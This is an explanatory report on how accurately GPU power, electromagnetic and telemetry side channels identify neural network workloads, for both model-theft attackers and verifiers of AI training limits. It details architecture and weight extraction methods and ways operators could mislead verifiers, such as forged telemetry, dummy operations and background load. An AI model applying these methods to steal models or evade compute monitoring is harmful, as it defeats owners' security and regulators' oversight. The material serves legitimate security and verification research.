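# How accurately power and side-channel data identify neural network workloads

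## What a neural network workload reveals, and how accuracy is scored

Most large neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. The current a GPU draws varies with the work it is doing, as do its temperature, the magnetic field around its power cable and the event counts in its internal registers. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of this kind that reveals something about the computation, and a trace is a recording of that effect over time. Researchers match the trace of an unknown workload against patterns from workloads they have already run, a technique called fingerprinting. They have used it to recover the architecture of networks (the type, number, size and connection of the layers, as distinct from the learned weights) and to distinguish training, which adjusts a network's weights on data, from inference,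 which runs a finished network to get outputs.

Two studies from 2026 report 97% and 98% accuracy on the second task. How meaningful such a figure is depends partly on physics, since a classifier can only use differences that reach the sensor, and partly on how accuracy is scored.

### Arithmetic, memory and power

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch uses a little energy. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of side-channel attacks, describes power variations that line up with particular operations, such as the multiply-and-add central to a network layer, and electromagnetic emissions that closely follow the switching. A probe on a supply cable can measure only the transistors' combined power draw, but this total is still informative because neural networks run the same layers in the same order over and over.

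The shape of a trace depends largely on whether the chip is calculating or waiting for data. A GPU keeps a network's weights in memory and has to fetch them before it can multiply by them. The standard way to reason about this is the roofline rule. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states it, throughput cannot exceed the smaller of P and B × I. P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. I, the arithmetic intensity, is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves.

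The H200 is an NVIDIA datacentre GPU that several of the studies use. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of GPU power recordings, lists its peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 4.8 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 206 operations per byte. A program that performs more operations than this for each byte it moves to or from memory is compute-bound and keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while a program that performs fewer is memory-bound and leaves them idle part of the time.

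### One step of training

A training step starts with the forward pass. The network turns a batch of examples into predictions, layer by layer, and a formula reduces their errors to a single number, the loss. Each layer's main computation is a matrix multiplication, C = AB, where A holds the previous layer's outputs and B holds the weights. This takes 2 operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the batch, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook that came out of work at Google DeepMind.

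The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute how the loss would change with each weight. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications. One combines the layer's inputs, A, with the incoming gradient to produce the gradient for the weights. The other combines the incoming gradient with the weights, B, to produce the gradient passed to the preceding layer. The backward pass therefore takes 4 operations per weight per token, which brings the total for both passes to 6, compared with 2 for inference.

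Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this as an unavoidable constraint on anyone hiding a training run, since a backward pass with twice the arithmetic flips more transistors and uses more energy. Training does use more energy per token, but it doesn't necessarily draw more watts at any given moment, because an inference server can process more tokens in the same time. Wang and colleagues also found that once a GPU nears its power limit, extra work increases running time rather than power.

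Each training step ends with the optimizer update, which changes the weights. The update needs little arithmetic, perhaps a dozen simple operations per weight regardless of how many tokens were in the batch, but it moves a lot of data to and from memory. The usual optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW, keep two running averages for every weight. These take about 8 bytes per weight, or 97 GiB for a model with 13 billion weights, by the figures in *Gefen* (2026). Even an efficient implementation reads four numbers and writes three for each weight, according to *NOVAK* (2026). At 4 bytes per number, that is 28 bytes of traffic for a dozen operations, or less than half an operation per byte. Memory traffic therefore limits the update's speed on a chip that needs about 206 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. For this reason, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification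 with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expected the update to be quieter than the forward and backward passes, and they name it as the part of training that stands out most (their measured spectra are covered later, with their experiment).

The weight update, the most telling part of a training step, is also the shortest. Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026), in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, timed six language models on a server with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The forward pass took roughly 29–34% of the time, the backward pass 58–65%, and the weight update and synchronization between GPUs the remaining 3–11%. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Chopper*, found the same order on eight AMD GPUs, with the optimizer contributing only marginally. In a one-second step, the update and synchronization together may therefore last between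 30 and 110 milliseconds.

Real training runs vary this pattern. With gradient accumulation, the program makes several forward and backward passes before each update. When a run saves a copy of its weights, computation largely stops and power falls to a plateau near the baseline, as Wang and colleagues recorded. Training across many GPUs adds a low-power phase to each step while the chips exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) bases its model of a training run on the alternation between computation and this low-power phase.

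The update is not always a separate phase. *GreedySnake* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which each layer's update runs as soon as that layer's backward pass finishes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) updates only a small set of added weights, which shortens the update and removes most of the weight gradients from the backward pass.

Inference runs only the forward pass, so it doesn't have to keep each layer's intermediate results for a backward pass. In the textbook's example, storing all of those results for a 64-layer model with 4 million tokens in a batch would take 84 terabytes. Memory use by itself therefore gives a rough indication of whether a workload is training or inference, but operators can reserve memory they don't need, and training programs can recompute intermediate results instead of storing them.

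### Prefill and decode

Language model inference has two phases. Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Decode then generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the weights.

The roofline rule explains why they differ. A weight in the common 16-bit format occupies 2 bytes and is used in 2 operations per token, so the intensity of the main multiplications, in operations per byte, is roughly the number of tokens that share one fetch of the weights. The intensity is about 512 for a 512-token prompt, well above the H200's threshold of 206, and about 1 for a decode step serving a single user. Serving many users at once raises the intensity of decode, but the chip must also read a separate cache of earlier tokens for each user, so the attention part of decode stays memory-bound at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large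 Language Models* points out.

Decode generally draws less power than prefill on datacentre GPUs. In a test of Llama 2 7B on an NVIDIA A800, *AIMeter* (2025) recorded a peak in prefill nearly 90 watts above the peak in decode. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found that language models ran well below the GPU's rated power and attributed this to decode. But on a laptop GPU and a small embedded board, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found essentially the same average power in both phases, because moving data took up so much of those devices' power budget. A classifier that relied on average power would therefore be unreliable if moved between different kinds of machine.

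A regular rhythm in the power trace doesn't reliably indicate training either. Wang and colleagues observed that when a server keeps a fixed number of requests in flight, the requests tend to finish and be replaced together, and the power trace repeats with a regular period, much as it does during training. Sparse or bursty requests produce a quite different trace from the same model on the same chip, so it matters which kind of inference a study recorded. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference traces are all prefill-style forward passes, with the same batch size as the training runs and no decoding. This isolates the contribution of the backward pass and the update very cleanly, but it leaves open how their classifier would label the trace of a chatbot generating an answer.

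### What the sensors pick up

The easiest signal to obtain is the GPU's telemetry. NVIDIA's management software, NVML, reports readings such as power, temperature and utilization to any program that queries it, and polling it adds almost no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second: two for utilization, two for clock speeds, two for traffic to and from the host computer, and one each for memory in use, power and temperature. Wang and colleagues polled ten times a second.

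An external probe on the supply cable samples far faster than telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop around the cable that responds to changes in the current's magnetic field, and sampled it at a nominal 10 million readings per second. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, sampled the same type of coil at about 200,000 readings per second. However, the probe provides only one channel, while telemetry provides nine. The coil also has no response below 34 hertz, so it measures fluctuations in current but not the GPU's average power draw.

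Electromagnetic measurements use a small antenna close to the chip or its wiring. They overlap with current measurements, because a Rogowski coil also senses magnetic fields, but a probe over the chip can pick up local activity that a measurement at the supply cable combines.

The remaining kind of signal comes from performance counters, hardware registers that count events such as memory accesses or executed instructions. They come closest to showing directly whether a program is compute-bound, but they are awkward to read on a busy GPU. Kurzynski and colleagues could collect only two or three at a time, and doing so forced kernels, the small programs a GPU runs, to run one after another instead of overlapping. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200–5,300% for one monitoring scheme built on NVIDIA's profiler, which would stretch a one-minute job to between 13 and 54 minutes.

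Telemetry's power readings can miss most of a program's running time, which affects every study that relies on them. In *Part-Time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a program that switched between heavy load and sleep at controlled intervals. They compared the reported power with the known pattern or, when they had physical access to the card, with an external meter. The reading changed only 10 to 50 times a second. On the A100, each new value was an average over just 25 of the preceding 100 milliseconds, so three quarters of the running time went unmeasured. The H100's "instant" reading behaved the same way. The same 325-millisecond program could register as 80 to 200 watts, depending on where the gaps fell.

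The averaging window differs on other GPU models. Older Volta cards average over 10 milliseconds in every 20, and Turing cards average over the full 100 milliseconds. The H100's default reading averages over a whole second, which leaves no gaps in coverage but blurs any shorter changes in power. Yang and colleagues also found that the error is about ±5% of the reading, rather than the ±5 watts stated in NVIDIA's documentation, so a 700-watt reading can be off by about 35 watts. Because the error is nearly proportional on any one card, comparisons on the same GPU are fairly reliable, but comparisons between cards are less so.

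A 50-millisecond optimizer update can fall entirely inside a 75-millisecond blind spot in telemetry. A classifier that uses telemetry therefore has to rely on the combined signal from many steps, whereas a fast probe can catch a single update. Wang and colleagues still attached this caveat to their A100 and H100 recordings in October 2026.

### Attackers and verifiers

Most published work on these signals takes the standpoint of an attacker trying to learn a network's architecture, its weights or its users' inputs, which the owner keeps secret. Mohammadi and colleagues cite estimates of more than $100 million for training models on the scale of GPT-4, so stealing a design can save a competitor a lot of money. The attacker may have physical access to the device, such as a smart camera, and attach a probe to it, or may rent time on the same cloud machine as the victim and use software to look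 for timing effects. In both cases the attacker needs detailed information, because the task is to pick out one design from a very large number.

A verifier needs to learn much less, only whether a given chip is training, but the chip's operator may be trying to deceive it. Verifiers would be needed under proposals to limit AI development by agreement, which often cap the computation used in a training run as a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model might be. A US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations until it was rescinded in January 2025. The same GPUs can train a new model or serve an existing one, so knowing where the chips are is not enough to determine whether anyone has broken such a rule. Enforcing a rule that restricts training but permits serving requires some way to tell the two apart on running hardware.

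Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared uses of large computing clusters are compliant and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They propose six layers of evidence, one of which is sensors such as power meters. These would mainly be used for compute accounting, which means checking whether the work an operator has declared adds up to the work the chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's activity from power if a state was determined to cheat, though less so if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record correctly labelled examples. In Kimpson's study, the verifier similarly starts by recording the work the operator has declared (decode, prefill and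 idling), then flags whatever departs from it.

An attacker can trust the sensor's readings, but a verifier also has to consider who controls the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp note that software controlled by the operator could forge telemetry or replay old readings. An external probe avoids this problem but requires physical access to the machine.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a verifier tests a classifier on 1,000 traces, 100 from training and 900 from permitted work, with these invented results:

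| Actual workload | Flagged as training | Passed as permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted work | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, here 80 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 93.5%. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of training that the classifier catches, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted work that the classifier wrongly flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%.

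Accuracy means little without a baseline, the score from always guessing the most common class. Here, labeling every trace "permitted" would be right 900 times in 1,000, which is 90% accuracy, but would detect none of the workloads that aren't permitted. The 93.5% is only 3.5 percentage points higher.

Macro-F1 gives the constant guess a low score because a rare class counts as much as a common one. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, where F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the table, F1 is 0.71 for training and 0.96 for permitted work, so macro-F1 is 0.84. The constant guess gets 0 for training and 0.95 for permitted work, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

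Both of the main 2026 results are well above the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Of Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 ordinary traces, 510 are from training, so always guessing training would be right 54.8% of the time. They reached 97% accuracy, with a macro-F1 of 0.955 over three classes (training, inference and non-AI work). In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, 867 of 1,404 runs are training, so the same guess would be right about 62% of the time. They report 98.2% accuracy. They also report a precision of 97.4%, a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%, which is more useful than reporting accuracy alone.

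Training makes up most of both collections, but it should be rare or absent at a site that has declared only inference. If the workloads are otherwise alike, recall and the false-positive rate can carry over to such a site, but precision and accuracy cannot, because they depend on the proportion of workloads that are training.

Each set of figures also depends on a chosen threshold. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a flag. They expect a regulator searching for covert training to set a low threshold and accept false alarms, while a cloud company that wants to keep its customers would set a higher one.

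The choice of test traces can also make an accuracy score misleading. Researchers usually build a classifier on some traces and score it on others. The first set is normally called training data, but this report calls it "fitting data" to avoid confusion with training as a workload. To get more use from a small set of traces, researchers use cross-validation, in which they divide the traces into, say, five parts, fit the classifier on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

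Randomly splitting trace windows between training and test sets can make the test far too easy. A one-minute run yields twelve five-second windows with the same model, the same batch size and nearly the same chip temperature. After a random split, almost every test window has others from its run in the training set. The classifier can then score well by matching windows from the same run, so the score doesn't show how accurate it would be on a new run.

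Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all related traces on the same side of the split, and the choice of group determines which conclusions the score supports. Gargiulo and Kulp grouped by model, so their 97% applies to language models absent from the fitting data, although every recording came from one H200. Kimpson used recordings from different days to develop the detector, set its alarm threshold and test it, which guards against a detector that depends on one day's conditions. This split does not test unfamiliar models, since all of Kimpson's AI workloads use the same small transformer. Grouping alone still leaves a closed-world test, in which every trace belongs to a class represented in the fitting data. An open-world test also includes kinds of work absent from the fitting data.

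## Laboratory experiments that recover architecture with physical probes

Researchers first tried to recover secret architectures, as an attacker would, from chips much simpler than a GPU. Later experiments on GPUs show how much an external sensor can reveal about individual layers and how quickly accuracy falls when the hardware or software is unfamiliar.

### Microcontrollers and small accelerators

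A microcontroller, a small processor found in household appliances, carries out one operation after another, so each operation has its own stretch of the trace. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina and colleagues used this to recover the structure and weights of networks on two common microcontrollers, an Atmel ATmega328P and an ARM Cortex-M3, from electromagnetic and timing measurements. Xiang and colleagues then measured the power draw of a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, with an external data-acquisition card. *Deep Neural Exposure* (Arefin and Serwadda, 2021) reports that the group could identify, with up to 96.5% accuracy, which of six networks the Pi was running.

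GPUs are harder to read because thousands of operations overlap. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues held an electromagnetic probe just above the chip of an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer with a GPU for devices such as cameras. Unlike CSI NN, this did not require opening the chip's package. They ran eight copies of each of 15 well-known image-recognition networks, giving each copy different random weights. They built a classifier from 15,000 traces of five copies of each network, then tested it on 900 traces of the other three. It identified the right network 99% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing.

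The 99% figure applies to new weights but not to new designs, since every test network used one of the 15 designs. Much of the information that distinguished the networks came from running time. For example, three sizes of the DenseNet network produced very similar patterns, but the larger ones took longer. The conditions were also favourable because the researchers slowed the GPU's clock to 76 MHz, used a signal from the board to mark the start of each inference, and collected the fitting and test traces on the same device.

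Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, in *AI Attacks AI* (2025), studied NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA design for an accelerator that runs only neural networks. They built it on a side-channel test board, ran Linux in the background, and measured power and timing. Their classifiers recovered the network's components, including the number and types of layers and the number of output neurons, rather than picking the network from a list. They report more than 95% accuracy on these components, but only for LeNet, an early and very small network for reading handwritten digits. In reviewing earlier work, they also describe an attack on Google's Edge TPU that took about three hours of computation per layer, which would be slow for a network with hundreds of layers.

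### Cutting a GPU's trace into layers

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recovered network architectures layer by layer on full-size GPUs, using a $3 magnetic sensor placed within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable. The sensor took about 47,000 readings a second. The method needed one recording of a network processing one batch of inputs, and the largest test network had 514 operations. CSI NN had handled at most seven layers, by the paper's count, and methods of its type could need tens of thousands of recordings.

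Most of their targets were convolutional networks, which process images. A convolution slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. An activation function then adjusts each resulting number by a fixed rule, and a pooling operation may shrink the image. The GPU has to finish each operation before it starts the next, so its power draw drops sharply and briefly at every boundary. These drops divide the trace into segments whose shapes depend on the type of operation. The values in the calculation made no visible difference to the trace at this sampling rate.

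A recurrent network then labels every reading in the trace with an operation. It processes 128 readings at a time, or just under 3 milliseconds, and uses the context before and after each reading because some operations usually follow others. A clean-up step merges neighbouring segments with the same label and removes implausible sequences, such as pooling before an activation function.

The researchers built the classifier from recordings of 500 networks and tested it on 64 others, most of them randomly generated. On an NVIDIA Titan V, it labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. But convolutions take so long that they account for 75% of the readings, so always guessing "convolution" would have scored 75%. F1 was 0.99 for convolutions, 0.59 for the sigmoid activation function and 0.50 for average pooling. Macro-F1 over all twelve operation types was 0.79.

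### Estimating the sizes of layers

Knowing that a segment is a convolution doesn't reveal the size of its filters or images. Larger layers take longer and draw power differently, so Maia and colleagues summarized each segment by its duration and its average signal in each of a series of equal time windows. They added the same summary of the next segment, because the work in an activation or pooling operation is roughly proportional to the size of the previous layer's output. They then used a separate small network to estimate each of the layer's settings.

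These estimates can contradict each other. A layer's output has to be the same size as the next layer's input, and the sizes within a convolution layer have to satisfy

output = ⌊(input + 2 × padding − dilation × (filter − 1) − 1) ÷ stride + 1⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Input, output and filter are widths in pixels. Padding is the width of a blank border around the image, stride is how far the filter moves each time, and dilation is the spacing between the pixels it reads (1 if they are adjacent).

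The researchers resolved the contradictions with integer programming, a method for finding the best set of whole numbers that satisfies given constraints. If x*ᵢ is the initial estimate of setting i, the program chooses the whole numbers xᵢ that minimize

Σ (xᵢ − x*ᵢ)²

while satisfying the size rules for every layer at once. It also requires the first layer's input to match the known size of the images, and every filter width to be odd, as they usually are in practice.

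Suppose a network's first layer has a known input width of 32. The estimates are 3 for the filter, 1 for the padding and 31 for the output, with stride and dilation both 1. The formula gives an output of 32 from the other values, so these estimates can't all be right. Changing the output to 32 carries a penalty of 1² = 1. Changing the padding to 0 and the output to 30 also satisfies the formula, but carries a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. The program therefore sets the output to 32, unless a conflict with later layers gives that choice a higher penalty.

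Unknown stride and dilation make the problem much harder because they multiply or divide other unknowns. They take only a few values in practice, so the researchers kept the initial estimates for both. The remaining problem is easy to solve even with more than 1,000 settings.

Across 1,804 convolution layers, the estimates of each setting were 96–97% accurate. Integer programming guarantees that the final network is valid, but the network can still be wrong because an incorrect set of sizes can also be consistent.

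### Why whole-network accuracy is lower

A recovered architecture is wrong if even one layer is misidentified. If a classifier identifies each layer correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of getting all 50 layers of a network right. It would need 99.8% accuracy per layer to raise that chance to 90%.

Maia and colleagues recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of their 64 test networks, or 62.5%. This figure covers only the types and order of operations, not layer sizes.

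The 96.8% accuracy for individual readings barely reflects many of the errors made on the other 24 networks. Activation functions make up 32% of the operations in the test networks but only 9% of the readings, because they finish so quickly. Mistaking one for another therefore has little effect on the accuracy per reading, even though it changes the recovered architecture.

Errors in real traces also tend to cluster in the same networks. The average test network has 89 operations. If each operation had an independent 96.8% chance of being identified correctly, only about 6% of networks would have been entirely correct, but 62.5% were. The researchers measured errors by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a sequence, divided by its true length. The average over all 64 networks was 0.118. Since 40 of them scored zero, the other 24 must have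 averaged about 0.31, or nearly one correction for every three operations.

An attacker may not need an exact copy of a network. Maia and colleagues reconstructed seven well-known networks and trained the copies on a standard set of small images. Six of the copies made from Titan V traces scored within one percentage point of the originals. The seventh, a copy of AlexNet, scored 3.6 points higher than the original, so either the copy was inexact or scores vary by several points between training runs. A copy that performs like the original is useful, but similar performance is weak evidence that the architecture is correct.

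### Reading a GPU from across a room

A sensor millimetres from the power cable generally has to be inside the computer's case. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues picked up the GPU's radio emissions from outside the case. Components such as the memory clock continuously emit radio waves whose strength varies with memory traffic. Each layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern, so an antenna tuned to 5 GHz can record the sequence of layers.

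Collecting labelled radio recordings is laborious, so Xiao and colleagues first trained their classifier on memory-activity logs from 2,300 network designs. Profiling software can record and label these logs automatically. They then adjusted the classifier with radio recordings of 260 more designs. It reached 97.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% when trained on radio recordings alone. The test used another 260 designs that were not in the training data, each run ten times on each of five consumer GPUs, for a total of 13,000 recordings. The antenna was normally one metre from the computer.

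The 97.6% is again the share of time points with the right layer label. Accuracy for layer settings, such as filter size, averaged 94.0% but fell to 78.3% for LSTM layers, an older design for processing sequences made up of many very short operations. The average edit distance was 0.14 and the test networks averaged 15 layers, so a typical reconstruction would need about two corrections.

When Xiao and colleagues fitted the earlier method of Maia and colleagues to the same recordings, it labelled 87.1% of time points correctly, with an edit distance of 0.49. Its accuracy per time point was only about ten percentage points lower, but its output needed more than three times as many corrections.

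Distance reduced accuracy more than walls did. On an RTX 3060 Ti, the layer labels were 86.7% accurate at five metres and 42.3% accurate at seven. Walls of wood, glass or concrete lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, from 97.1% to around 96%.

The test set included variants of BERT, a relatively small language model, and the classifier recovered their layer sequences with an average edit distance of 0.093. For Llama, a much larger family of language models, Xiao and colleagues published a trace but no reconstruction. Their study didn't cover models split across several GPUs, which they left for future work. Large language models usually run this way, so the results don't yet extend to a typical AI server.

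### Tensor cores and weights

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the weights of a network whose architecture they already knew. They targeted tensor cores, the units in modern NVIDIA GPUs that perform matrix multiplications. Earlier work had extracted weights only from a GPU's slower, general-purpose units.

Overwriting a stored number takes more energy when more of its bits change, so with a known input, the predicted energy differs slightly for each possible value of a weight. The researchers choose the value whose predictions correlate best with many recordings. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and threads in a group often multiply the same weight by different inputs. Horvath and colleagues therefore predicted the energy used by the whole group, because this prediction matches the measured signal better than one for a single thread.

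Researchers placed a probe close to the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They chose the inputs so that each result depended on only one unknown weight. Recovering each weight typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, compared with millions in earlier work on the general-purpose units. For one weight, combining three related moments in each recording reduced this to about 10,000. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so the experiment is still far from copying one.

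In a separate, exploratory experiment, the researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the GPU, and later 100 centimetres away behind glass. They kept one weight fixed in some runs and randomized it in others, and found a statistical difference between the two sets across 300,000 recordings. This shows that information about the weight reaches the antenna, but doesn't by itself reveal the weight's value. The researchers estimate that finding a single 16-bit weight could require searching up to 2⁴⁴ possibilities, or about 18 trillion. They consider this feasible mainly for models fine-tuned with LoRA, where an attacker who has the public base model needs only the small set of added weights.

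They tuned the antenna to the GPU's core clock because they expected its signal to carry more detail about individual numbers, even though the memory clock's emissions were much stronger. Xiao and colleagues needed only the pattern of operations, which shows up in the stronger memory signal and can identify a layer from a single run. A verifier checking whether a chip is training also needs the pattern of operations rather than the weights.

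### Power readings from a desktop computer and its ports

In a 2021 study, Arefin and Serwadda identified neural networks running on an ordinary desktop computer with an RTX 2060 GPU. They read the GPU's built-in power sensors with a free program called GPU-Z and used no external probe. Their classifier correctly identified which of ten image-recognition networks was running 82.8% of the time when the inputs were varied pictures, and 73.6% of the time when they were all pictures of cats and dogs.

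They describe a plain 70–30 split of the recordings, so recordings from a single session could be in both the training and test data. Accuracy was much lower in a harder test, in which they trained a classifier on seven basic networks and had it assign variants of these networks to the right family. It was right 42% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When they trained on all 32 variants and asked for the exact one, accuracy was 64%, compared with about 3% for guessing.

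In *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) took measurements from outside the computer's case. They built a small device that plugs into a display or USB port, draws a little current, and records how that current fluctuates. The ports share a power supply with the GPU, so a sudden change in the GPU's load slightly disturbs the current at the port. The device took 40,000 readings a second on a computer with an RTX 2060 Super.

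In a test with ten families of networks, a classifier using data from the HDMI display port was 87% and 94% accurate on two sets of images. Its accuracy was 68% and 76% when it had seen only one variant from each family and had to match the other variants to their families.

The USB results are harder to interpret because accuracy in the ten-family test rose from 71% and 57% to 98% and 99% when Arefin and Serwadda added an "unknown" class. An extra class normally makes classification harder, and it slightly lowered the scores at the HDMI port. Arefin and Serwadda don't explain the increase, so the lower USB figures are safer to use.

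### The results side by side

| Study | Device | Sensor and distance | Networks and recordings | Result | Did the observed party change its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues (CSI NN) | Two microcontrollers | Electromagnetic probe at the chip, plus timing | Up to 7 layers; potentially tens of thousands of recordings | Structure and weights recovered | No |
| Horváth and colleagues | Jetson Nano | Electromagnetic probe just above the chip | 15 known networks; 900 test traces | 99%, whole network chosen from the list | No |
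| Gupta and colleagues | NVDLA on a test board | Power measurement with physical access, plus timing | One target, LeNet | Over 95%, layer types and settings | No |
| Maia and colleagues | Titan V | Magnetic sensor, millimetres from the power cable | 64 unseen networks; one recording needed per network | 96.8% of readings; 96–97% of layer settings; 62.5% of operation sequences exact | Only in separate tests of defences |
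| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Antenna, normally at 1 m, tested to 7 m | 260 unseen networks; 13,000 test recordings | 97.6% of time points; 94.0% of layer settings | No |
| Horvath and colleagues (near the chip) | Jetson Orin Nano | Electromagnetic probe at the chip | One known network; about 100,000–300,000 recordings per weight | All 288 weights of one layer | No |
| Horvath and colleagues (at a distance) | RTX 4090 | Antenna at 25 and 100 cm | One known language model; 300,000 recordings | Statistical trace of one weight | No |
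| Arefin and Serwadda (2021) | RTX 2060 | The card's own power sensors | 10 known networks; 100 images per set | 74–83%, whole network chosen from the list | No |
| Arefin and Serwadda (2024) | RTX 2060 Super | Current sensor in an HDMI or USB port | 10 known families; 100 images per set | HDMI 87–94%, USB 57–71%, network family | No |

### Unfamiliar hardware and deliberate interference

A classifier trained on one card often works on another card of the same model. Maia and colleagues trained a classifier on recordings from one GTX 1080, and it labelled 94.5% of readings correctly on a second GTX 1080 in a different computer. They then trained on five of six GPUs at a time and tested on the one left out. Accuracy ranged from 61.3% for the oldest card to 93.9% when the training data included closely related GPUs. When they trained on all six, accuracy was between 88.6% and 96.5%.

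Xiao and colleagues found much the same, with accuracy averaging 70.5% when the training and test GPUs came from different generations. Software also affected accuracy. A classifier trained on networks running in PyTorch, a common programming library, scored 66.9% on networks running in another library, TensorFlow. Training on networks from both libraries raised this to 95.0%.

An attacker can buy the same GPU as the victim but may not know which software the victim uses. Inspectors with access to a site could record reference traces on the actual machines, which Scher and Thiergart thought would make classification easier. The inspectors would probably have to record new traces after software updates. Maia and colleagues expected updates to alter the signal and kept software versions constant in their experiments.

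None of these studies tested an operator who was trying to mislead the observer, but Maia and colleagues tried some defences against their own method. In one, they added operations whose results the network discarded. The classifier labelled these operations correctly, but the recovered architecture was wrong because a magnetic trace can't show which results the network uses. Inference slowed in proportion to the amount of extra work.

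They also ran unrelated work on the GPU at the same time. Accuracy started to fall noticeably when that work added about 35 percentage points to the GPU's utilization, and dropped below 50% when it added 45 to 50 points. A program that kept the GPU fully busy distorted the signal completely. However, the researchers trained the classifier only on clean recordings, so the test measures how well interference works against an unprepared observer.

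Constant background work might hide a network's architecture from someone trying to copy it, but it would not hide that the chip is busy. A verifier could notice that a GPU declared for occasional inference was never idle.

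## Experiments that identify networks from software-visible signals

Operating systems and GPU drivers report power draw, memory use, clock speeds and event counts to programs on the machine, so an observer with an account there may not need a physical probe. Arefin and Serwadda, for example, identified networks from a graphics card's own power sensors. A program that shares a chip with a neural network can also time how much the network slows it down. Studies of these signals assume very different levels of access, from an administrator's right to profile the GPU to an ordinary user account, and the level of access affects how accurately the signals identify networks.

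### Profiling with administrator rights

Developers use NVIDIA's profiler, nvprof, to see which kernels a program runs on the GPU, how often it calls each one and how long they take. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) used these profiles to identify all 36 image-recognition architectures in a version of PyTorch's vision library. It assumed that the attacker has the network as an executable file and can run it on a GPU with profiling switched on, which normally requires administrator rights.

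The researchers collected 50 profiles of each network on a Quadro RTX 8000. Each profile covered ten inferences and recorded only totals and averages, not the order of the kernels. They fitted classifiers to 38 of each network's profiles and tested them on the other 12. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, identified the right architecture every time, whereas guessing would be right about 3% of the time. It could do this with just three numbers, which were the total times spent in a convolution kernel and in a comparison kernel, and the average time per call of a kernel that rescales a layer's outputs.

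In that test, the same trained networks supplied the profiles for both fitting and testing the classifiers. The researchers therefore tried copies that had been trained on other images and had 10 output classes instead of 1,000. Accuracy was still 100%, and five of the seven types of classifier needed only one fitting profile per architecture. A network runs the same kernels every time, so its profiles hardly vary.

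The profiles also included the GPU's clock speeds, temperature and power draw, which ordinary users can often read without a profiler. A classifier that used only these readings was at best 60% accurate. The networks, GPU and data split were the same in both cases, so the drop from 100% to 60% is a good measure of what the kernel timings add.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also replaced PyTorch with a modified copy that logs its operations. They could then read the architecture of every network in the library from the log, without a classifier. An inspector who controlled the software could do the same.

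WAVE (Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also relies on NVIDIA's profiler, separates families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200–5,300% for it. That overhead may be acceptable for an occasional spot check, but not for a server that handles customer requests all day.

### Processor power from inside a container

Some cloud services run neural networks on ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of GPUs. Intel and AMD processors report their own energy use through an interface called RAPL. Linux now hides these readings from ordinary users because researchers showed that the readings can leak secrets. But Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found in *DeepTheft* that a program could still read them from inside a Docker container, an isolated environment common in cloud computing. They reported this to Docker in July 2023, and its security team prepared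 a fix, so this method may no longer work.

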